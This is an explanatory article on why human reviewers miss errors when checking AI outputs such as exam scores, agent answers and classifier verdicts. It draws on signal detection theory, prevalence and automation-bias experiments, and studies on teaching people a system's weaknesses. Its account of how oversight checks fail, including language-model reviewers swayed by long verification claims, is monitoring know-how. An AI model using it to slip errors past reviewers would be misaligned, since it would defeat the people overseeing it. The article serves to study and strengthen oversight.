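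The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification, which combined a checklist of requirements for the answer with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. They recognised 92, 83 and 100 per cent of the right answers as right, respectively. The ranking is only suggestive, because the tasks differed between the formats and each percentage for wrong answers rests on 23 judgements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure had looked reasonable.

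Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the specification, with links from each requirement to the relevant step in the trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and two of the four were wrong. The agent had made these errors itself, though the researchers chose which answers to show. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73 per cent) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77 per cent) with the new interface.

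According to figures reconstructed from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old and the new interface, a hit rate of 54 per cent. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from no longer rejecting right answers. Participants rejected 2 of the 24 right answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. Each average comes from eleven judgements, and the statistical interval around the difference only just excludes zero. If the effect is real, a checklist full of green ticks may leave an organisation worse off, because confident overseers are less likely to ask a colleague than unsure ones. Participants who did find an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface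 and 271 with the old one, though this difference is less certain.

Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely, and many of them redid the agent's task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this evened out the results between the two interfaces. The hit rate of 54 per cent therefore reflects more than a quick glance at each answer.

### Cases in which checking helped

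Checking every output still removed a substantial share of the error in these experiments, though far less than an examination office would assume from a reviewer's signature. In the last agent study, half of the answers were wrong, compared with about a third of those that participants accepted. The Greek teachers brought a grade that was three points off to within two points on average.

On scores that nobody had tampered with, the EduPanel experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the system's comments. For example, all twelve experts had accepted a biology video that placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and the system pointed out the mistake. The size of the gain is doubtful because the reference scores came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. Against references built only from the experts' blind scores, the gain shrinks to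 between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Some of the gain may also come from practice, because no group scored the videos a second time without the AI.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of AI advice for people to check. Its 450 participants reported illegal social media posts and chose the provision of German criminal law that each post violated. One version of the AI assistant highlighted a single provision and briefly explained why. Another highlighted nothing and gave arguments for and against several provisions. When the researchers put errors in the advice, participants with the second version chose the right provision more often than those with the first. The first version allowed faster decisions when the advice was correct.

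The second version gave no proposed answer to approve, so participants had to decide for themselves. That may well be why they did better, but it also means they were doing the task themselves with an assistant's help, which an organisation that automates grading wants to avoid. Each participant also saw only one post with faulty advice.

A simpler remedy is to warn people. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93 per cent of participants who were warned that the AI could make mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 82 per cent of those who were not warned. But people who noticed one error may have missed others. The EduPanel experts were also warned, and they flagged fewer than half of the planted errors. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, thinks that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong",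 and her team is developing a training programme that shows teachers when their judgement is likely to fail.

People don't always catch errors, even when the evidence is in front of them and they only have to compare it with the output. People checking the emissions tables caught the wrong digits this way, but the Greek teachers missed errors even though they had the evidence in a list and only needed to count to five.

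### The rates side by side

The table gives the rates for the experiments with known errors. The hit rates for the doctors and the agent studies are calculated from the published counts and averages.

| Source | Who checked what | Share of outputs that were wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers, one grade each | all | none; 46–65% of the error remained on average | none |
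| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts, scores for teaching videos | 26 of 106 | 44% | 10% |
| PC Med Project, on Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors, drafted replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 25–35% | none |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers, figures from tables | 4 of 7 | 31–82%, by kind of error | 79% on one difficult table |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old interface | 12 employees, answers from an agent | half | 54% | 8% |
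| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | the same 12 employees | half | 54% | 0% |

The column showing the share of wrong outputs needs the most caution. Researchers need many errors to measure a hit rate in an hour, so at least a fifth of the outputs in each experiment were wrong. Some real systems are wrong that often. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that leading models matched the degree class awarded by human markers for only about half of more than 750 essays. But organisations are more likely to hand a task to a system that does it well. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), for instance, found high overall accuracy when a language model graded handwritten mathematics from two university courses, point by point against the instructors' marking schemes.

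When errors are rarer, a check with the same rates can add more errors than it removes. If the tutor with 160 answers performs like the EduPanel experts and changes every score she flags, she introduces as many errors as she corrects when about 18.5 per cent of the scores are wrong. If only 5 per cent are wrong, there are 8 errors. She corrects three or four of them but makes about 15 correct scores wrong, leaving roughly 20 errors. She can avoid most of these new errors by rechecking each flagged score before she changes it, but she may not have time.

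Her hit rate may not stay at 44 per cent either. A reviewer who keeps finding errors has a reason to keep looking, but she loses it after reading a hundred correct scores in a row. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Dong and colleagues used only errors of at least two points that a viewer could verify from the video, and a system that is usually right may well make subtler ones.

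## Why do careful reviewers miss errors?

Suppose two tutors both wrongly leave the zero on the answer about the even numbers. The first has read the answer and believes it deserves nothing. The second suspects it deserves a point but isn't sure enough to overrule the system. Explaining the function again would help only the first tutor, and encouraging tutors to object sooner would help only the second.

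Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two cases. Langer and colleagues apply it to oversight by treating an error in the system's output as the signal. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and her criterion is how much evidence of an error she needs before she objects.

### Sensitivity and criterion

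Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ is the sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A reviewer with a positive c leans towards accepting outputs, and one with a negative c leans towards objecting.

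The experts in the EduPanel experiment flagged 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, their d′ was about 1.13 and their c about 0.72. This means they were moderately good at telling errors from correct scores and wanted fairly strong evidence before objecting.

A reviewer with these rates who checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, catches 22 errors, misses 28 and questions 95 correct outputs. If she became readier to object, so that c fell to 0 while d′ stayed the same, she would catch 36 errors but question 272 correct outputs. If instead her d′ rose to 2 and her false-alarm rate stayed at 10 per cent, she would catch 38 errors and still question 95 correct outputs. A manager who looked only at the hit rate would think the two changes about equally good.

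Accuracy, the share of outputs that a reviewer judges correctly, can hide the difference too. In an experiment where 40 per cent of the outputs are wrong, the original reviewer and the one who objects more readily both score about 71 or 72 per cent. At work, where 5 per cent are wrong, the first scores 88 per cent, the second scores 71 per cent, and someone who accepts every output without reading it scores 95 per cent.

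Accuracy alone can mislead, as a recent experiment with AI reviewers shows. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a long account of how carefully an assistant had verified them. As the account grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent, while the hit rate across all five models stayed above 99 per cent. That model had become too suspicious, but someone who saw only its falling accuracy might have concluded that the long account had made it accept more errors. Two of the five models barely changed, and people may react differently from the models.

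If each of the 95 false alarms turned a correct output into a wrong one, the 1,000 outputs would contain 123 errors after review, up from 50 before it. The break-even error rate of about 18.5 per cent, calculated earlier from the same two rates, is based on this assumption.

The assumption is more realistic for some decisions than for others. If the output is a pass or a fail and the reviewer makes the final decision, objecting to a correct output makes it wrong. But a tutor who doubts a score will usually mark the answer again before changing it, and may well reach the same score as the system. The EduPanel experts only rated their agreement, so their objections introduced no errors.

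If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, a second look must dismiss about 77 per cent of the mistaken objections and keep all the genuine ones for review to break even. That seems achievable when the objections were slips, but less likely when the reviewer has misunderstood something. The workers who rejected a correct emissions figure because they didn't know the accounting rules would probably reject it again. The second look also takes time, because the reviewer has to recheck 117 outputs to remove 22 errors.

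Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs. Someone must then choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms, and two tutors with different standards will disagree about which scores were errors.

### When errors are rare

The figure of 22 caught errors may be too optimistic, because about a quarter of the scores in the EduPanel comparison were wrong, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The classic demonstration is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which observers searched pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding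 nothing give up each search a little sooner.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them could not change an answer after giving it. These ten missed 10 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19 per cent when one in ten did and 31 per cent when one in fifty did. Their false-alarm rate fell as tools became rarer, from 0.70 to 0.22 to 0.06 per cent.

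Applying the formulas to these averages gives a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. On these figures, the observers could tell a tool from a toy as well as before but wanted more evidence before they said so. The false-alarm rates are based on a handful of key presses, so the similarity of the d′ values may be partly luck. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports the same pattern in other studies of rare targets and adds that searchers look at fewer objects in each picture. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, also describes a stricter criterion and shorter searches.

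The other ten observers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4 per cent of the common tools and 10 per cent of the rare ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often see the rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. This explanation fits a task in which people answer every three seconds or less. It did not explain the results of later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, where people who could correct themselves still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

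Part of the shift in criterion is sensible. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the standard rule for the best criterion. Applied to oversight, the rule is to object only when the evidence favours an error by a ratio of more than

(1 − error rate) / error rate × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm, the ratio is 19 to 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.13 who followed this rule would object to about two of the 1,000 outputs, one of them mistakenly. She should object as readily as a neutral reviewer only if a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. A tutor who seldom objects to a good grading system may therefore have adjusted correctly to what she has seen. But if an undeserved fail is much worse than a wasted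 minute, she accepts scores too readily.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Specialists who read breast X-rays missed 30 per cent of cancers when the images were mixed in with their ordinary clinical cases, but 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect of how common the targets were, and they thought radiologists might escape the effect because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. The later result counts against this, so spending a minute on each answer may not protect a tutor either.

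Reviewers can also miss a particular kind of error because it is rare, even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that turned up more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that turned up less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Similarly, a tutor who has found several wrongly withheld points may watch for more of them and still overlook the only answer that the system has matched to the wrong student.

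All these results come from searches through pictures. Judging whether an argument about even numbers deserves a point is a different task, so we can only guess how large the effect is in grading.

### Attention over a long watch

Unlike the prevalence effect, which depends on how often errors occur, vigilance decline depends on how long someone has been watching. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

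Mackworth's observers could not look again at a jump they had missed, because it was over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs from vigilance experiments in this way, because the image stays in view until the expert moves on. Exam answers also stay in view, so a tutor whose mind wanders can reread one if she notices the lapse. Watching a browser agent click through web pages in real time is closer to Mackworth's task, since a wrong click may be gone from the screen before the overseer looks up.

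Reviewers may miss errors because they are tired or because errors are rare. These causes are easy to confuse, since someone who finds few errors has usually also been checking for a long time. Fleck and Mitroff's rare-tool block had 1,000 pictures, while the others had 200 each. But the observers who could correct themselves looked at as many pictures and missed far fewer tools, so tiredness cannot explain most of those misses. The difference matters to a manager because a break may restore a tired tutor's attention but won't make errors more common.

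### An answer already on the page

Unlike the people searching for tools, a tutor who checks an AI grader can see the system's score. Researchers began to describe automation bias in the 1990s, largely from studies of aircraft cockpits, where crews sometimes missed a problem because the automated system hadn't announced it. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) looked for this bias in breast screening, using simulated computer advice. In four experiments, 36 to 39 non-experts each looked at 300 mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. A message beside the image gave the computer's verdict, which was right two-thirds of the time. Participants relied too much on the message, so wrong advice led them to make errors.

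Participants missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" rather than "Cancer Likely") and appeared only when the system flagged a cancer. In the other arrangement, every image had a message, so a cancer the system missed was labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Patterson and Kunar had expected an explicit all-clear to discourage a full search. An AI grader that prints a score beside every answer resembles the second arrangement, because an ordinary-looking score works as an all-clear.

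A reviewer may also stick to an answer because it came first, whoever gave it, which is called anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what share of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 45 per cent among those who saw 65 and 25 per cent among those who saw 10.

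In the experiment with the Greek teachers, some believed that the wrong grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, so the two tendencies can be compared. Those who believed it came from an AI left slightly more of the error in place when the grade was too harsh, but there was no reliable difference when it was too lenient. Automation bias in the strict sense therefore explains a small part of the error the teachers left uncorrected. The rest may come from anchoring, respect for any colleague's judgement or reluctance to change a grade, which the experiment cannot separate.

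Reviewers may be adjusting their criterion to the machine's answer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, while others also saw verdicts prepared with the language model GPT-4, 70 per cent of which were correct. A hit means recognising a theme that was present, so the criterion, c, measures how much evidence people wanted before they said yes.

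People who worked alone were very cautious, with a criterion (c) of 1.16. The criterion was about 0.19 lower for those who saw the AI's verdict and about 0.34 lower for those who also saw explanations and signs of uncertainty. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. In both groups that saw the verdict, the criterion also dropped between the first ten puzzles, which came with feedback, and the last ten, which did not. Benk and Miller compare the recommendation to a "moving anchor" and call the shift a hidden bias.

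"Bias" may be too strong a word. A c of 1.16 is far from neutral, so the people with AI advice moved towards the middle. Whether that is bad depends on how many puzzles contained the theme and on which mistake is worse. The shift would be harmful in a forensic laboratory, the setting of Benk and Miller's opening example, because a premature yes there can incriminate an innocent person. They also say that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they base this on how much their participants, who were lay people, already knew about the task.

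### How much a reviewer can add

Even a reviewer who is immune to all of this may have little to contribute, because the system may simply be better at the task. In Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the measure of her contribution is a ratio:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the system's. H(X) is the entropy of her decisions, or how uncertain an observer is about what she will decide, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's output. A tutor's responsibility is 0 if she approves whatever the system produces, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions have no connection with the system's. A tutor who tossed a coin for each answer would also score 1, so the ratio measures how independent her decisions are of the system's, not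 how good they are.

In the 2019 experiment, Douer and Meyer had 60 students play quality inspectors in a factory. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed an automated classifier's judgment of the item. The researchers controlled how well participants could tell defective items from intact ones by changing the overlap, and each participant worked with both a weak and a strong classifier. Four items in ten were defective, and participants learned after every item whether they had been right.

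| Participant's d′ alone | Classifier's d′ alone | Best possible d′ together | Measured d′ together | Responsibility in theory | Measured responsibility | Self-rated responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The second row represents an overseer whose system is much better at the task than she is. A perfectly rational participant would have followed the light nearly always, which would have given a responsibility of 12 per cent. The real participants trusted their own eyes too much and reached 46 per cent. Their d′ with the classifier's help was 2.0, lower than the classifier's alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. In the last row, where person and classifier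 were equally good, the pair did better than the classifier alone because each had information the other lacked, which is a reason to keep people involved.

Participants in Douer and Meyer's experiment rated their own contribution lowest when they had least to contribute. This may explain why one of the computer science groups in the grading workshops felt useless. Reviewers who feel useless can therefore be right, and a friendlier interface would only hide how little they contribute.

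Reviewers can also misjudge how much they contribute. In Douer and Meyer's analysis, participants' ratings of their own contribution depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on how much they had really contributed. The tutors in the workshops had no figures for the grader's accuracy, but the organisers had told them that organisations only use very good systems. That could have made them feel useless even if their checking was badly needed.

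Two systems with the same sensitivity can leave very different amounts of work to a person. Douer and Meyer's model predicts that a weak inspector's responsibility rises from 12 to 73 per cent if the strong classifier flags items at the slightest suspicion. Such a classifier catches 99.6 per cent of the defects but also flags 65 per cent of the intact items. The inspector's work then matters more only because she has to sort out so many false alarms.

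### Can per-item review be repaired?

Forming an opinion before seeing the system's answer protects a reviewer from anchoring, but she may still miss errors. In breast screening, the specialist traditionally reads the image before switching on the computer's marks. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory evidence that people find more cancers this way than when they see the marks from the start. But the EduPanel experts also judged first, and they still missed more than half of the planted errors. A reviewer may not be confident enough in her own opinion to object to the system's answer.

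Reviewing without a verdict also means doing the task again. Benk and Miller tested a version in which people got tools for exploring the evidence but no verdict. These participants' criterion did not differ reliably from that of people who worked alone, so the shift in criterion had largely gone. They took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, about two-thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds taken by people who saw a verdict, with no measurable gain in overall accuracy.

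If the reviewer judges independently anyway, an organisation can combine her judgement with the AI system's instead of asking her to approve the system's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a scheme in which a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person settles their disagreements. If all three are right 80 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, the first two agree on the right answer in 64 per cent of cases. The second person reviews about a third of the cases and adds another 26 per cent of correct answers, bringing overall accuracy to about 90 per cent.

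The advantage disappears when the system is much better than the people. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time and each person 80 per cent, the scheme is right 94.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the system alone. *Beyond AI advice* finds that people who accept a superior system's advice freely can outperform the scheme even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad. The scheme also depends on the tutors and the system making independent errors. If they all give full marks to fluent but wrong answers, they will agree on those errors and nobody will take a second look.

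Explanations take less work than a second judgement because the reviewer only has to read them, but in Benk and Miller's experiment they produced the largest shift in criterion and no reliable gain in sensitivity. Similarly, in the study of browser agents, a clearer display of the agent's steps left the hit rate unchanged and made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. An explanation helps if it contains something the reviewer can check, such as the passage where a student lost a point, but one that merely sounds reasonable gives the reviewer another reason to agree.

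Designers have therefore tried to force people to think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs with 199 people, such as making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion or wait for it to appear. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The tutors in the workshops already found the work tiring, and a compulsory pause before every score might well make it intolerable.

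Just offering people a chance to reflect seems to do little. One of Benk and Miller's groups saw the AI's verdict and could also explore other interpretations of the puzzle. Their criterion was 0.21 lower than that of people who worked alone, about the same shift as when people saw only the verdict.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to remove the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. None of these methods makes errors less rare. Showing searchers which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference, and neither did splitting the display in two. Making them wait before answering did not remove the effect. Filming them improved detection in general but left the gap between common and rare targets. Asking which item looked most like the target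 did remove the effect, but it returned when people also had to say whether that item was the target.

Becker and colleagues helped people find more targets by planting extra ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays whose contents the researchers knew, and telling the students after each one whether they had been right, raised the hit rate on the real displays without a measurable increase in false alarms. The students took about 8 per cent longer over displays without a T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76). They also had a fifth more displays to search, each followed by three seconds of feedback. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

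Other researchers have had less success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven remedies, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, though it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same images.

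An examination office could plant wrong scores in a tutor's pile in the same way, as long as it chose them carefully and removed them before the marks went out. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two different letters, and the planted displays helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them most often. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned what to look for rather than searching more thoroughly. A tutor who keeps seeing planted addition mistakes will presumably get better at spotting them, so the office needs to know which errors the system really makes.

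## Does knowing a system's strengths and weaknesses help experts find its errors?

An examination office can find out which mistakes its AI grader makes by marking some answers independently and comparing those marks with the grader's. If the mistakes are concentrated in a kind of answer that a tutor can recognise, she can spend her twenty minutes on those answers. The tutors in the grading workshops also thought of this, but they had only hunches about which kinds of answer the grader got wrong most often.

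### Error rates by group

The office first draws a random sample of answers, for example from last term's test. Someone who knows the subject marks them without seeing the system's scores, which might influence her. She sorts the answers into groups she will recognise in the next pile, such as answers to the same question, and works out the share of each group that the system scored wrongly. Because the sample is small, she also needs a range showing how far chance may have shifted that share. In the next pile, she starts with the group that has the highest error rate or the one where errors do most harm.

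Suppose she marks ten answers to each of the four questions and gets these results:

| Question | Wrong scores among ten | Estimated error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 2–40% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 2–40% |

Question 3's error rate in the sample is three times that of questions 2 and 4, but the intervals (calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples) overlap so much that the true order could be different. Even question 1, where she found no errors, could have an error rate of a quarter. If the system got exactly 10 per cent of the scores wrong on every question, about one in four samples of this size would still have three or more errors on at least one question, and the tutor would then spend her time on a weakness that doesn't exist.

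With forty answers per question and the same proportions, the interval for question 3 would shrink to 18–45 per cent and those for questions 2 and 4 to 4–23 per cent. But she would have to mark 160 answers, as many as she hopes to avoid marking, which is worthwhile only if the office can use the results for several terms. Finer groups need even more marking. If she split each question into answers with no points, some points and full points, each group would have only three or four of her original forty answers.

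Checking where a system is weak can find many more errors than checking the same number of answers at random. Suppose 16 of the 160 scores are wrong, as in the earlier example, with ten of the errors in question 3 and two in each of the other questions. Twenty answers chosen at random contain two errors on average, while twenty answers to question 3 contain five. If she checks twenty answers to question 1 instead because of an unlucky sample, she can expect to find one. At these error rates, if she samples ten answers per question, question 3 will have more errors in the sample than any other question about seven times in ten.

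Six of the errors lie outside question 3, so she would miss them even if she checked all forty answers to it perfectly. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measure this limit, along with how error-prone a group is:

coverage = wrong outputs in the group / all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs in the group / correct outputs in the group

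Question 3 has a coverage of 10/16, or about 63 per cent, and an error ratio of 10/30, or 0.33. Coverage is the highest hit rate a reviewer can reach by checking only that group. Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching people about if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least a third of its outputs were wrong. They add that a lower ratio may justify a warning where mistakes are dangerous.

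They applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems that test 49 different skills. For the language model GPT-3.5, five skills reached the threshold and together accounted for 37.6 per cent of the errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2 per cent, so a reviewer who checked only that skill would have missed at least 88 per cent of the errors. The analysis leaves out one skill on which accuracy was zero, which would have been the easiest weakness to teach. In a separate set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, every subject reached the threshold for GPT-3.5, so a warning about weak subjects would not have helped a reviewer choose which answers to check.

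Both models are old, and two are too few to establish a trend. But developers have good reason to fix the largest clusters of errors first, so the errors that remain in a good system may be harder to find by looking for clusters.

### Which weaknesses people can learn

Some of a system's weaknesses are too complicated for a person to keep in mind. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Online workers saw objects on an assembly line, each with a verdict from an AI called Marvin on whether it was defective. Accepting the verdict earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Nobody could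 judge the objects unaided, so workers could earn well only by learning when Marvin failed.

One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 or so rounds, before she realised that colour didn't matter. Workers earned more when one combination of two features described all the errors than when two such combinations did. They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

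Workers also learned more when Marvin's errors were consistent. They improved with practice when Marvin failed on 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and on none of the others. When it failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the others, they barely improved, and the share who chose the best action stayed close to half.

The pay may explain part of that last result. If Marvin is wrong 15 per cent of the time, accepting its verdict earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so a worker who had understood the pattern might still have preferred the safe button. But Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove careless ones, and they probably removed some slow learners too. They advise developers to prefer systems whose errors are simple and consistent, even if those systems are slightly less accurate.

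Learning a system's weaknesses is harder for a tutor than for players of the game. Marvin's users learned after every object whether they had decided correctly, whereas a tutor who leaves a wrong score in place usually hears nothing more about it. Students may complain about scores that are too low, but they hardly ever complain about undeserved points. After several terms, the tutor could be convinced that the system is too strict when it is just as often too generous. Experience therefore can't replace a sample of independently marked answers.

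An expert's knowledge of a system can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues describe how people learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over many interactions. An update that makes the system more accurate can still make people perform worse with it, they argue, if the new version fails where people had learned to trust the old one. They measure an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version also gets right.

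Suppose an update removes all ten errors from question 3 but adds six errors to the six already in the other questions. The new version makes 12 errors instead of 16 and still gets right 138 of the 144 answers the old one got right, a compatibility of 96 per cent. The tutor still checks twenty answers to question 3, where she used to find five errors and now finds none, so the pile goes out with 12 wrong scores instead of 11. To prevent this, the office would have to mark a new sample whenever the supplier changes the model.

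### Teaching people where a system fails

Researchers have also tried telling people about a system's weaknesses directly. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people fought simulated battles with an AI's help. The researchers made the AI fail under certain conditions, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the condition knew when not to use the AI, and could lure enemies out of that corner so that it would work. A university could do something similar by rewording an exam question that its AI grader handles badly.

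*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that a description of a system's behaviour should be actionable, simple and significant (about behaviour that is common or has serious consequences). "The grader often gives no points to correct answers in everyday language, so compare the meaning with the model answer" would meet these standards if it were true. "The grader has trouble with difficult questions" would not, because the tutor couldn't use it to decide which answers to open or what to change.

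*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a complete training course. Software looks for clusters of cases in which people and the AI perform differently. A language model describes each cluster in words, and the software refines the description by comparing the cluster with similar cases outside it. Users then study the resulting rules and practise applying them. According to Stringham and colleagues, this training made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam-style questions with help from GPT-3.5.

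Stringham and colleagues then looked for the reason. Groups of questions with high error rates did exist, so they tested whether software could find them. A second language model rated how well the generated descriptions matched the known weaknesses, on a scale from 1 to 5. Mozannar's method never averaged more than 3.25. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.2 and 4.5 depending on the model and the test. These scores measure only whether the known weaknesses appear among the descriptions. A method would score just as well if it also invented weaknesses, which would waste the time of a tutor who believed them.

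They also suspected that the original experiment had measured the wrong thing, because a person may know that the AI is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question. They asked 20 people, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied descriptions from the earlier experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). No comparison group judged the questions twice without studying the descriptions, so some of the gain may come from having thought about the questions before.

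The lesson also lowered the share of correct judgements on some topics, from 64 to 12 per cent for questions about moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent for questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A tutor could make the same mistake with a rule about "unusually worded answers", because she has to decide what counts as unusual.

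Knowing that an AI is likely to fail should help experts more than lay people, because experts can usually work out the right answer themselves. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, a 2026 study, offers some support for this. Experts checked a language model's answers to scholarly questions, first without guidance and then with an inventory of error types. Without the inventory, they rarely noticed invented citation details, and one expert did so only because the error was in the expert's own name. With it, five experts found such errors, though some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time. The experts also found kinds of error that the inventory didn't include.

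Knowing how a system works is different from knowing its strengths and weaknesses, and may not help people find its errors. Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The workshop tutors had asked for the AI's decision process to be transparent, but this result suggests that a list of its usual mistakes might have helped them more.

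### Are the experts' hunches right?

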